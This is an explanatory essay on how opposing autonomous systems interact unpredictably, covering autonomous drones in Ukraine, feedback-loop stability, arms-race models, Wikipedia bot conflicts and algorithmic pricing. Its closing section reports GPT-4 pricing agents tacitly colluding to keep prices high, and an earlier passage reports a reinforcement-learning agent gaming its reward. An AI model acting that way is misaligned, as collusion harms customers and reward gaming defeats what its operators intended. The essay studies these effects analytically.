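# Unpredictable interactions between opposing autonomous systems

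## What counts as an unpredictable interaction between opposing systems?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides and acts without a human approving each action. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Rival armed forces build such systems, and rival companies build civilian ones. An unpredictable interaction occurs when two opposing systems meet, react to each other, and together do something that neither owner tested or intended.

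Suppose an attack drone with software that picks its own aim point is flying towards a fuel depot, and an automated interceptor flies up to meet it. The drone is programmed to turn away from any object closing from behind, and the interceptor steers towards its target's predicted position two seconds ahead. Each time the drone turns, the interceptor changes course, which makes the drone turn again. After a dozen such exchanges, both aircraft are over a housing estate that neither operator had considered, and the drone's software is searching the camera's view of the ground for anything that resembles a fuel tank.

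The duel is invented, but its participants resemble real systems. Russia has attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with drones that choose their final aim point on board. Ukraine is testing unmanned platforms that detect and track Russia's Shahed attack drones by themselves, according to *Російський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом убив трьох цивільних у Запоріжжі* in the Ukrainian outlet Главком.

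### Policies, training and games

A policy is the rule by which a system maps what it observes to what it does. Programmers can write a policy by hand, like the evasion rule above, which another programmer can then read, or they can have a computer learn it from examples. Developers of self-targeting drones typically train the vision software on thousands of images of a category such as "military truck" or "person", as International Business Times explained in *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, so nobody writes down what a truck looks like. A system's training distribution is the range of situations and opponents it met in training or testing. A truck under a tarpaulin may lie outside that range, and the owner then can't predict much about what the software will do from good test results.

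Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, an Electronic Frontier Foundation paper for defence planners, Eckersley (2018) points out that such a system generates its own training data by acting and follows the reward exactly as written. In one of his examples, a simulated speedboat circled to collect bonus points instead of finishing the race.

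In self-play, a policy trains for a contest against copies or earlier versions of itself. This method naturally suits zero-sum games, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Training aims for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone. Suppose an attack drone can come in high or low and an interceptor can guard only one of the two heights. In equilibrium, each side picks at random with equal odds, and the drone gets through half the time. If the interceptor guards the high approach 70 per cent of the time, a drone that always flies low gets through 70 per cent of the time. Real confrontations differ from zero-sum games in that both sides can lose, for instance when their machines start a fight that neither government wanted. A zero-sum reward cannot represent such a shared loss.

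Some policies keep learning after deployment. Others are frozen, meaning their developers stop the learning before deployment. A frozen policy follows a fixed rule, but its behaviour can still change, because a frozen interceptor will do something new whenever its target does.

Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that no single member's program contains and that is hard to foresee from the members alone. Daniel Trusilo of the University of St. Gallen, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, notes that in a swarm of cooperating drones the individual drone may become less predictable while the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable, and that the same property makes the swarm harder to defend against. Whether emergence is a fault therefore depends on whether one looks at the drone or the swarm, and on whose side one is. But Trusilo's swarm has an owner who wants the whole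 to work, whereas two opposing systems have no such owner, and no engineer is responsible for how they behave together.

### Where the surprise comes from

An interaction between opposing systems can be surprising because of secrecy, gaps in testing or the particular combination of systems. Asking what would have prevented the surprise helps distinguish these causes.

Scharre (2016) observed in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that rivals do not share their algorithms. Neither side can therefore calculate how the other's machine will respond. Publishing the algorithms would solve this, but it would also let an enemy exploit the machine's known reactions, so the secrecy is rational. Even so, some information gets out. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* that Ukrainian investigators recovered unencrypted computing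 modules from Russian drones and read both the stored terrain images and the code listing which classes of object to attack. An intelligence service can evidently learn a good part of how an enemy's system is programmed to behave, at least for the version it recovers intact.

Knowing the rules an enemy system follows is of limited use to an owner who has never tested their own system against it. Eckersley warns that learned systems can behave very badly outside the conditions of their training, such as in rare weather, when human behaviour changes, or when an adversary deliberately creates strange sensory data. More testing helps, but testers can rarely get hold of the enemy's newest machine.

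The interaction between two systems can cause trouble even when both are fully disclosed and each has been carefully tested on its own. Suppose two robotic patrol boats follow the same two public rules: point the targeting radar at any stranger within five kilometres, and fire on anything that points a targeting radar at you. Each boat passes every test against a silent target, because such a target never triggers the firing rule. When the boats come within five kilometres of each other, both fire, even though neither has malfunctioned and both programs are running as written. In other pairs, the trouble builds up over many rounds and depends on the loop gain, the factor by which one full round of action and reaction multiplies a disturbance.

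Anyone who had both programs could find the boats' clash in a simulation. Secrecy and joint dynamics are worse in combination because the only test that would expose the problem needs the enemy's cooperation. Eckersley goes further and describes the interactions between opposing nations' systems as "impossible to model". That is clearly too strong for the boats. It may be right for two large learned policies that react to each other many times a second, and contests between machines can test whether it is.

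### Neighbouring cases

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone with onboard targeting approached a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and killed three people. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that an opposing machine caused the collision. It looks like the drone malfunctioned on its own, as it could have over an undefended city.

Hacking is also a separate matter, because an intruder who alters a weapon's code or takes over its controls has replaced the owner's policy and chosen what the weapon does next.

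A surprise in battle does not qualify if one side planned it. Tom's Hardware reports that Zaporizhzhia's defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to throw off image recognition. If the sheeting makes a drone fly past a tank, the result may surprise the drone's developers, but it is what the defenders wanted, so it is an ordinary ruse of war. The distinction is less clear when a trick has effects that its inventor did not foresee. For example, an automated decoy might draw a drone off its target, as the decoy's designers intended, but the drone might then settle on a lorry parked beside a school, which neither side intended.

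### Normal accidents, with an enemy added

The sociologist Charles Perrow called some accidents "normal" because they follow from how a system is built, even when no one has been unusually careless. He pointed to two features of such systems, complex interactions and tight coupling. Complex interactions let parts with no obvious connection affect each other in unplanned ways. Tight coupling means that one part's output quickly becomes another's input, so a failure spreads before anyone can step in.

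Scharre retells the standard example, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in the emergency system closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown it. A pressure-release valve then stuck open, and its indicator also failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one.

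Calling an accident "normal" means that it will happen eventually, even if it is rare. If each use of a system carries a small chance *p* of such a failure, the chance of at least one failure in *n* independent uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which approaches certainty as *n* grows. With *p* at one in 100,000, it reaches about 63 per cent after 100,000 uses. Scharre applies this reasoning to the American Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, during a campaign with possibly millions of chances for such a mistake. The theory therefore predicts that accidents will happen but, as Scharre concedes, often can't predict how frequently. This makes it hard to refute and of limited use to a commander comparing two weapons.

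His own contribution was to add an enemy. Everyone who works at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, whereas a weapon exists because of an adversary. Scharre lists six ways in which competition opens up further failures:

- incomplete information;
- an accelerated pace of interactions;
- unanticipated interactions between adversarial systems;
- hacking;
- spoofing, which means sending false data;
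- behavioural hacking, which means exploiting an opponent's predictable reactions.

The list mixes accidents with attacks. Hacking, spoofing and behavioural hacking are deliberate. Incomplete information and a faster pace make accidents more likely and leave less time to stop them. Only the entry on adversarial systems describes two machines interacting in a way that neither owner expected.

Assuming that uses are independent and have a fixed failure probability *p* is a fair model of leaky seals, but it doesn't hold against an adversary, who will try to repeat any failure they discover. The problem is worse when many weapons run copies of the same program. Scharre notes that thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way, while a whole fleet of identical weapons can.

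For Scharre, effective control over an autonomous system means being able to predict its behaviour in the environment where it operates and correct it when it goes wrong. An opposing machine undermines prediction because it is a part of that environment the operator does not know, and it undermines correction because it forces the system to act quickly, leaving less time to intervene. The argument is persuasive, but its evidence came from power plants, spacecraft, stock trading and air defence, not from two autonomous weapons in contact with each other. Applying it to that case in 2016 was therefore a reasoned analogy.

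### How much a human still decides

Scharre distinguishes three kinds of human control. With a human "in the loop", the machine stops and waits for approval. With a human "on the loop", it carries on unless its supervisor intervenes. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene in time.

Defensive systems fall into the first two groups. C-RAM, an American system that protects bases against rockets, artillery and mortars, uses radar to find and track incoming rounds and marks no-fire sectors around friendly aircraft. When Scharre described the system in 2016, a person pressed a button to authorise each engagement. Other defences have only a human supervisor, because a mass missile attack could overwhelm people who had to approve every shot.

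The Harpy, a radar-seeking loitering munition, leaves its operators less to decide than HARM, a conventional anti-radar missile. HARM flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has already picked. The Harpy can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours, search a wide area for enemy radars and dive into one. Its operators choose the area and the moment of launch without knowing which radar it will hit.

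In the war between Russia and Ukraine, AI guidance mostly takes over late in a drone's flight. Krone's *KI am Schlachtfeld* describes "pixel lock", in which a pilot marks an object in the camera picture and the onboard computer steers to it even if the radio link breaks. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, wrote in Salon in September 2026 that one Ukrainian module guides a drone over the last 500 metres. Drones with such functions seem to be a small percentage of the millions that the two sides have deployed.

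Reports of greater autonomy vary in quality. The Zaporizhzhia strike has the best support because investigators had the wreckage. They found a targeting computer, code naming the objects to attack, and no remote-control antennas, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. McAuliffe calls it a less comprehensive form of autonomy, which fits the facts better because people chose the petrol station and software chose only the point within it. She reserves the stronger description for the V2U, a drone that Russia reportedly fielded in early 2025. Variants recovered late that year had no external communications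 equipment, which suggests that a V2U can select targets alone but doesn't show how often one has done so.

The Ukrainian cases rest on statements by interested parties. In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone manufacturer said that ten quadcopters had autonomously killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut two years earlier. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, accepts this as probably the first such killing. But the drones sent back no video, and the count of the dead came from piloted drones that inspected the area afterwards, according to Tom's Hardware. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) qualified its summary with "If true", and McAuliffe cites reports that the drones were on a preprogrammed mission, in which case they may not have selected any targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, has also claimed that a drone that picks its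 own targets has carried out strikes in occupied Crimea. Ukraine has not mass-produced that drone.

None of these cases involves two autonomous systems reacting to each other. The technology is also less mature than the headlines suggest. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute said in December that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* reports that Danylo Tsvok, the head of Ukraine's defence AI centre, speaks of automating part of the chain of engagement and says that full autonomy is not the goal.

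The two armies have different official rules on human control. Ukraine's defence ministry requires a person to verify targets in the final stages, although Krone found no law that does. Russian officials also speak of human control, but they mean the power to alter, limit or switch off a system, and they do not stress confirming each target. Jamming weakens both positions. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that once a drone loses its link, only the inputs from before launch still count, so the enemy's electronic warfare helps determine how much a human decides.

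In November 2026 the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave themselves two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. If inspectors enforced such a ban by testing each weapon separately, against only silent targets, both patrol boats would pass.

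## Why can two systems that each work alone misbehave together?

A silent target does not react to a patrol boat, so the boat's output does not affect its input. Control engineers call this an open loop. If a second boat reacts to the first boat's output and the first then reacts to the second, each boat's output becomes the other's input, and the two open loops become one closed loop. Whether a small disturbance dies away or grows in a closed loop depends on both machines.

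The second system can be as simple as an inert object. *Impedance and Interaction Control* (Hogan and Buerger, 2005) describes a simple robot, a mass *m* that a motor pushes against friction *b*. Its controller pushes harder the further the robot is from its goal (with strength *P*) and the longer the error has lasted (with strength *I*). Alone, the robot is stable as long as *I* is below *bP*/*m*. Once it grips an object of mass *M*, the limit drops to *bP*/(*m* + *M*). With *b* = 1, *P* = 100 and *m* = 10, the limit for the robot alone is 10, so setting *I* to 5 seems to leave a comfortable margin. But an object as heavy as the robot lowers the limit to 5, and anything heavier makes the robot swing back and forth by a growing amount.

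The engineer can usually weigh the object first. Where that is impossible, Hogan and Buerger point out a circular problem: the easiest way to identify an unknown object is to touch it, but guaranteeing stable contact requires already knowing the object well. The problem is worse with a rival's weapon, because the two systems may first interact in battle.

### Loop gain

The gain of a system is the largest factor by which it can enlarge a signal. Suppose system A answers a change of size 1 in system B with a change of at most γ_A, and B answers A with at most γ_B. The loop gain is the product γ = γ_A × γ_B. A disturbance of size *d* comes back after one full round as at most γ*d*, after two rounds as γ²*d*, and so on. If γ is below 1, all these echoes together add up to no more than

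*d*(1 + γ + γ² + …) = *d*/(1 − γ).

With γ_A = 0.5 and γ_B = 1.6, the loop gain is 0.8 and the total cannot exceed five times the original disturbance. At a loop gain of 0.95, the limit is twenty times, so even a stable pair can swing a long way before it settles.

Zames (1966) showed in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one* that the same principle also holds for systems that change over time or respond out of proportion to their input. His result, now called the small-gain theorem, is that if γ_A × γ_B < 1, limited disturbances produce only limited responses anywhere in the loop.

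A's owner can in principle measure γ_A in a laboratory. If γ_A = 0.5, the guarantee covers a rival with a gain of 1.9 but not one with a gain of 2.1. Neither side can calculate the loop gain alone, because each needs to know the other's gain.

The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. It depends only on the size of each reaction, not its direction, so a pair of systems whose large reactions cancel each other fails the condition despite being stable. This exception is most useful to someone who knows both machines. For certain classes of system, *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* shows that a modified version of the condition is both necessary and sufficient for stability against a whole range of perturbations. An owner who must be safe against any rival up to a given strength is in roughly that position and can't count on the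 reactions cancelling.

### The $23 million book

In the spring of 2011, a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology book. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Michael Eisen, the biologist who headed the laboratory, tracked the prices of the two new copies for more than a week and reported his findings in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

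A seller named profnath set its price once a day at 0.9983 times that of another seller, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook moved to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. The product of the two factors is about 1.268, so prices rose by nearly 27 per cent a day and doubled about every 2.9 days. At that rate, a $100 book takes about 41 days to reach $1.73 million, so the spiral had probably been running for over a month before the laboratory saw it. Prices peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook followed at $134.97, again 1.2706 times as much.

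Each rule works well by itself. If a competitor stays at $40, profnath's rule sets a price of $39.93, bordeebook's sets $50.82, and neither price changes after that. Eisen guessed that profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than every other seller. He thought bordeebook probably did not have the book and needed a margin to buy it elsewhere if an order came in. In his account, the sellers never confirmed either motive, but the multipliers are well supported because he could check them against public prices every day for a week.

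*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses the term "emergent behaviour" only for behaviour that cannot be deduced from the individual components. Read strictly, this definition excludes the book prices, because anyone who knew both sellers' pricing rules could have predicted the spiral with one multiplication. But neither seller knew both rules, and neither rule alone would have produced a price of $23 million.

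A loop gain below 1 would not necessarily have given the sellers a good price either. If each had set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, the loop gain would have been 0.9966 and the price would have halved about every 204 rounds, falling towards zero. Engineers call a system stable if disturbances die away, even if it settles at a bad value.

### Richardson's arms race

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker, began to write the causes of war as equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the pair that became famous:

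dx/dt = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

dy/dt = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the arms levels of two countries, and dx/dt and dy/dt are how fast those levels change. The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, while *a* and *b* measure how strongly the burden of its own arms restrains it. The terms *g* and *h* represent grievances that persist whatever the other side does.

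If *y* stayed fixed, *x* would settle at (*ky* + *g*)/*a*, so each extra unit of *y* eventually adds *k*/*a* to *x*. Likewise, each extra unit of *x* adds *l*/*b* to *y*. The loop gain is therefore *kl*/*ab*, and the pair is stable when *ab* is greater than *kl*.

With *a* = *b* = 1, *g* = *h* = 1 and *k* = *l* = 0.8, the loop gain is 0.64 and both countries settle at an arms level of 5. If a crisis pushes both up to 6, the excess halves every 3.5 units of time. Raising *k* and *l* to 1.2 makes the loop gain 1.44, and there is then no arms level at which the countries settle. Starting from zero, each reaches a level of about 32 after 10 units of time and about 268 after 20.

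A country that reacts with strength 1.2 is not unstable in itself. If its neighbour reacts with strength 0.8, the loop gain is 0.96 and the pair settles. The pair is also stable, however strongly both react, if one country disarms whenever the other arms, because its coefficient is then negative and *kl* falls below zero. The small-gain theorem can't show this because it ignores the minus sign.

Smith notes that three countries may be unstable together even when every pair of them is stable. For instance, each country might restrain itself with strength 1 and react to each of the others with strength 0.6. Any two of them are stable, with a loop gain of 0.36. When all three arm together, each country's combined reaction to the other two is 1.2, which exceeds its restraint of 1, so the arms race escalates without limit. Testing a system against each rival separately would not reveal this instability.

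The model has done poorly at describing how governments arm. Smith reports that most surveys find limited evidence of stable equations of this kind in military spending. India and Pakistan appeared to fit better between 1962 and 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. Armaments can also grow exponentially because of pressures inside each country, without any reaction to the rival. Richardson described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". An autonomous system with a frozen policy fits that description better than a government does, although its rule may be far from linear.

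### Delay

Reactions take time, and a late correction can do harm. Someone who steers a boat by a compass reading from ten seconds ago keeps turning after the boat is already on course, then turns back and overshoots again.

Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, calculated how much delay Richardson's pair can tolerate. In their version, each country responds both to its rival's arms and to its own as they stood a time τ ago. Writing *D* for *ab* − *kl*, which must be positive, they found that the balance survives only if τ is below

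π[(*a* + *b*) − √((*a* + *b*)² − 4*D*)] / 4*D*.

For the stable example with *k* = *l* = 0.8, this comes to about 0.87 units of time. A country with *a* = 1 and no rival can tolerate a delay of up to about 1.57. So at a delay of 1, each country settles down when left alone, but the two together oscillate.

The two systems can misbehave together because each one's rival adds to its correction. When *x* is above its balance and *y* is equally far below, *x* comes down because of its own burden, with strength 1, and because its rival looks weak, with strength 0.8. A combined correction of 1.8 tolerates less delay than a correction of 1. When the delay exceeds the limit, the systems move more like a seesaw than an arms race, with one high while the other is low and then the reverse. In the linear equations these swings keep growing. Faria and Martynyuk show that with nonlinear terms they may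 settle into a regular cycle or break away, depending on the shape of those terms.

Their paper also corrects an earlier analysis by a researcher named Hill, who had put the critical delay three times too high. His formula gives a critical delay of 2.6 for the example above, but that pair oscillates at any delay over 0.87.

If each country knows its own arms at once and only its view of the rival is late, a pair with *ab* greater than *kl* is stable at any delay, because delaying a signal doesn't make it larger and the small-gain theorem still applies. Faria and Martynyuk therefore go too far when they conclude that beyond some reaction time peace is impossible even if both sides want it. Their result depends on each country's restraint arriving as late as its reaction to the rival. Machines can have either kind of delay. A heavy drone may read its own speed instantly but turn slowly, which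 makes all its corrections late.

Faster machines can still have this problem. If every reaction in the example becomes ten times as strong per unit of time, the tolerable delay shrinks tenfold, to 0.087. Quicker decisions are therefore safe only if the sensors and engines speed up as well.

### Thresholds

Tests with small disturbances can miss an unstable loop if the systems react only above a certain threshold. Suppose two rival radio transmitters each ignore any rise in the other's power of less than 10 watts and respond to a larger rise by increasing their own power by 1.5 times that amount. A 9-watt rise produces no reaction, so a tester who tries only small disturbances measures a loop gain of zero. Above the threshold, the loop gain is 2.25, so an 11-watt rise triggers a rise of 16.5 watts, then one of 24.75 watts, and the tenth response is a rise of 634 watts.

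The threshold can also be a physical property of the other system, such as its mass, that no one programmed. Hogan and Buerger note that the fault in their first robot often goes unnoticed because most robots are much heavier than the things they lift. The fault could matter in space or under water, where a robot can handle objects of enormous mass.

A group's behaviour can also change once it passes a certain size. In *Forged at the Edge of Chaos*, US Air Force officers Byrnes and Olson propose weapons made of many simple devices and compare such a group to ants in a terrarium. Four ants wander about with little interaction, but past some number, perhaps 40 or 400, they begin to organise themselves. The officers want to exploit this effect, and they accept that it will be hard to predict from the individual devices. An uneventful trial with four drones on each side is therefore weak evidence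 about what will happen in a meeting of four hundred.

### Why testing does not cover the pair

Suppose each of two machines has 100 behaviours, such as climbing, turning left or switching on a radar. Testing each machine's behaviours separately takes 200 tests. When the machines interact, there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible pairs of behaviours at each step. That makes 100 million possible sequences over two steps and a trillion over three. A computer that simulates a million sequences a second would take about twelve days to cover three steps and more than 300 years to cover four.

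Testing is easier than the count implies for anyone who has both programs. Two fixed programs that make no random choices follow a single path from each starting point, so the tester has to vary only the starting points. Someone who has just one program must allow for anything the other might do, which means 100 possibilities at each step and 100 million over four steps.

Most of these pairings are harmless. Two drones that both turn away from each other, or that never come within sensor range, need no further study. Because bad pairings are rare, any one encounter is unlikely to go wrong, but testing can easily miss them. If one pairing in 10,000 causes trouble, a tester who tries 500 at random has about a 5 per cent chance of finding it.

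### Bounds that need no knowledge of the rival

An engineer can avoid counting the possible interactions by limiting how the system responds to any of them. Hogan and Buerger apply this approach to robots. Nobody can predict how a robot will move on contact without a full description of the object it touches, but the relation between the force on the robot and its resulting motion depends only on the robot, so the designer can shape that relation in advance.

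The booksellers could have done the same with one line of code. If profnath had refused to price any book above $200, bordeebook's copy would have stopped at $254.12. Profnath could have set this cap without knowing that bordeebook existed, and such a cap holds whatever any rival does. A system can also limit its gain. By the small-gain theorem, a system whose gain never exceeds 0.5 is safe with every rival whose gain stays below 2. Zames also proved a theorem with a condition on the kind of response instead of its size. Roughly, if neither system can give out more energy than it has taken in, and one of them always absorbs some, the loop stays bounded even at high gain.

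Under their assumptions, these guarantees let an owner rule out a runaway loop without knowing an enemy's code. However, an interceptor that responds to each swerve at half strength is easier to dodge, so its owner gives up some combat performance for stability. The 0.5 limit also relies on a guess that the rival's gain is below 2, and the energy condition works only if the rival's system meets it too, which an enemy has no reason to ensure. If a system keeps learning during the encounter, its gain may also drift away from the value its engineers measured.

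Switching off one's own machine when things look wrong can cause new problems. Bernhardsson and Åström's lecture slides, *Control System Design*, describe processes with two controllers that counteract each other, where connecting or disconnecting one dramatically affects the other. Suppose opening a valve raises a pressure by 1 unit, but a second controller then lowers it by 1.5. Engineers who adjust the first controller under those conditions will set it to open the valve when the pressure is too high. If someone then disconnects the second controller, the first will respond to high pressure by opening the valve and driving it higher. Two rivals' machines do not share a valve, but a machine that has settled into a pattern against an active opponent may likewise do something new when that opponent stops acting.

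## What have interacting algorithms done outside war?

Separately built programs interact every day on websites and exchanges, and some of these interactions leave public records of a kind that no army would release. Wikipedia's are perhaps the most complete, because the site stores every version of every page. Volunteers write bots that edit its articles without a person approving each change. Because the volunteers work independently, two bots can end up editing the same page under conflicting instructions.

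### Wikipedia's bots

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, looked for conflict between bots in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. They counted reverts, which undo another editor's change by restoring an earlier version of the article. On the English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times over the decade, while the human average was 3. Successive reverts by bots were typically about a month apart. Bots also returned each other's reverts more often than people did, and some pairs kept reverting each other for years.

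The figure of 105 is less alarming than it looks, because bots make far more edits than people and a smaller share of bots' edits are reverts. Bots on the Portuguese Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 185 times, compared with 24 on the German one, but the difference disappears after adjusting for how much each group edits. Most of the disagreement involved bots that maintained links between language editions. In early 2013, many editions began taking those links from a shared database, Wikidata, and Tsvetkova and colleagues believed that the conflict they had observed then stopped.

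In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) argued that most reverts between Wikipedia bots were not conflict. In March 2013, a program called Addbot reverted 146,614 edits by other bots in 20 days to delete links that Wikidata had made redundant. Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group, a volunteer committee that vets bots, had approved the job beforehand, but anyone who only counted reverts would classify it as the biggest bot fight in the site's history.

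Renaming articles can also make bots appear to be in conflict when they aren't. After an editor renames an article, some old titles forward readers to a page that forwards them again, and bots fix this by pointing those titles directly to the article. In February 2009 an editor added spaces around the dash in "Japan–United States relations", and Xqbot updated a forwarding page to match. Later that year another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the forwarding page back. The database therefore shows DarknessBot reverting Xqbot, although both bots ran the same open-source code and did their job correctly.

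To find out how common such cases were, Geiger and Halfaker compiled a list of 6,522 bot accounts and extracted 561,936 bot-on-bot reverts from articles in seven language editions of Wikipedia, up to the end of 2016. Half of these reverts undid an edit that was at least 62 days old, and 93.9 per cent were never reverted in return. The researchers read individual cases to identify the kinds of work that produced reverts. They then sorted the reverts by applying more than 60 search patterns to the edit summaries, the short notes in which bots describe their changes, and checked random samples of each kind. Repairing forwarding pages and links between languages accounted for 95.8 per cent of the reverts.

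About 3.5 per cent of the reverts were known fights, had the word "revert" in the summary or fitted no category, so Geiger and Halfaker concluded that at most 4 per cent were real conflict. A stricter count included only the suspicious reverts that came within 180 days of the original edit and were part of a repeated clash between the same two bots on the same page. That left 3,007 reverts, or about 0.5 per cent.

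Two Wikipedia bots, Mathbot, which maintained lists of mathematical topics, and FrescoBot, which tidied up links, reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone noticed. Mathbot wrote its links in a long form that FrescoBot shortened every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. In July 2016, AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II reverted each other 41 times on a single page in four days, and 396 times across 15 pages. A bug made Cyberbot II delete part of a reference instead of adding an archive link, and AnomieBOT kept repairing the damage.

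That second fight also exposes a weakness in the classification. Cyberbot II kept describing its edits as rescuing sources while it was deleting them, so a search of edit summaries could misclassify a malfunction as maintenance. The 180-day limit also excludes slower fights. Sampling reduces the first problem, and neither seems large enough to restore the claim that bot fights are widespread. Geiger and Halfaker have the better case on how often bots fight, but their own examples support the narrower claim that two well-meant programs can undo each other's work for years.

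### Prices that stay high

The two Amazon booksellers' programs drove a price up to an absurd level. Pricing programs can also settle on a price that benefits both sellers at their customers' expense. Economists call this tacit collusion if the sellers have no agreement, and they usually explain it by each seller's fear that the other would retaliate against a price cut.

Suppose two petrol stations each earn €1,000 a day by charging a high price. A station that undercuts its rival earns €1,800 that day, but the rival retaliates and both earn €400 a day from then on. If a station values tomorrow's profit at δ times today's, keeping the high price is worth 1,000/(1 − δ), and undercutting is worth 1,800 + 400δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the high price is better when δ is at least 800/1,400, or about 0.57. Sellers who value future profit this much can therefore keep prices high without communicating.

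Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could discover this by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit *Q* of charging each possible price after each possible recent history of prices. After every round, it updates the entry it has just used:

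new *Q* = (1 − α) × old *Q* + α × (profit + δ × best *Q* in the new situation)

The learning rate α determines how far one round's result moves the estimate. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to explore.

The economists ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, each until the programs' behaviour stopped changing. Prices typically ended somewhat below what a monopolist would charge but well above the competitive level (the equilibrium of a single round). The effect was weaker with three or four sellers but still substantial. Nobody had told the programs to cooperate or programmed them to punish price cuts, but if one program cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

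### Learned collusion or an artefact?

High prices alone do not prove that the programs have learned to collude. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), whose Q-learning programs also restricted competition. The effect was even larger in programs with no memory of past actions, which could not have punished a rival and had probably just failed to learn the best strategy. Calvano and colleagues argue that their result is different because they observed the punishments and found that the programs' behaviour was close to optimal.

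Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, doubt that this matters in practice. They found that Q-learning takes too long to reach collusive equilibria to be relevant to a firm's aims. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, although prices began to rise much earlier. 300,000 rounds take more than 800 years at one price a day, or about seven months at one a minute. The competitors must also use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule that Den Boer and colleagues tried earned more. They think that much synchronisation suggests that firms would need an explicit cartel agreement.

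*Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that Q-learning firms that neither communicate nor share data have a calculable chance of locking in high prices permanently, and that tests that look for punishment can miss it. This would not count as collusion under the stricter definition, which requires a scheme of reward and punishment. Customers pay the high price whether or not it counts, and neither seller programmed it in either case. The distinction matters more for predicting what happens when one seller changes its software. A program that punishes price cuts gives its rival a reason to keep prices high, whereas a high price that persists because both programs failed to learn may fall sharply as soon as one seller installs a better program.

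The objection about slow learning does not apply to large language models, which are trained before they are deployed. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two simulated firms a pricing agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4. In each of a run's 300 rounds, an agent saw up to 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written the round before. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or retaliation.

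The economists compared two versions of these instructions in 21 runs each. One repeated that profit came first. The other encouraged the agent to try risky or aggressive options and added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices were above the competitive level under both, but clearly higher under the first, which brought total profits close to a monopolist's. A shopkeeper choosing between the two wordings would have little reason to expect this difference.

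The agents' notes sometimes mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding one. Over 3,024 trials, the agent's next price rose by an average of about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. This is good evidence that such notes raise prices, but the effect is small, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars. Concern about price wars therefore explains at most part of the high prices. The paper also reports similar overall results with a much newer model, GPT-5.2.

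The main experiment paired two copies of the same model, so it is open to part of den Boer and colleagues' criticism of Q-learning. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) examines what happens when language-model agents differ, and concludes that unequal patience undermines high prices. For example, if one of the petrol stations has a δ of 0.9 and the other 0.5, the second falls below the threshold of 0.57 and does better by undercutting, however patient its rival is. Fish and colleagues found that high prices survived when the firms used different kinds of agents, and also when the agents were told to discount the future. It is still unsettled how much agents must differ before high prices break down.

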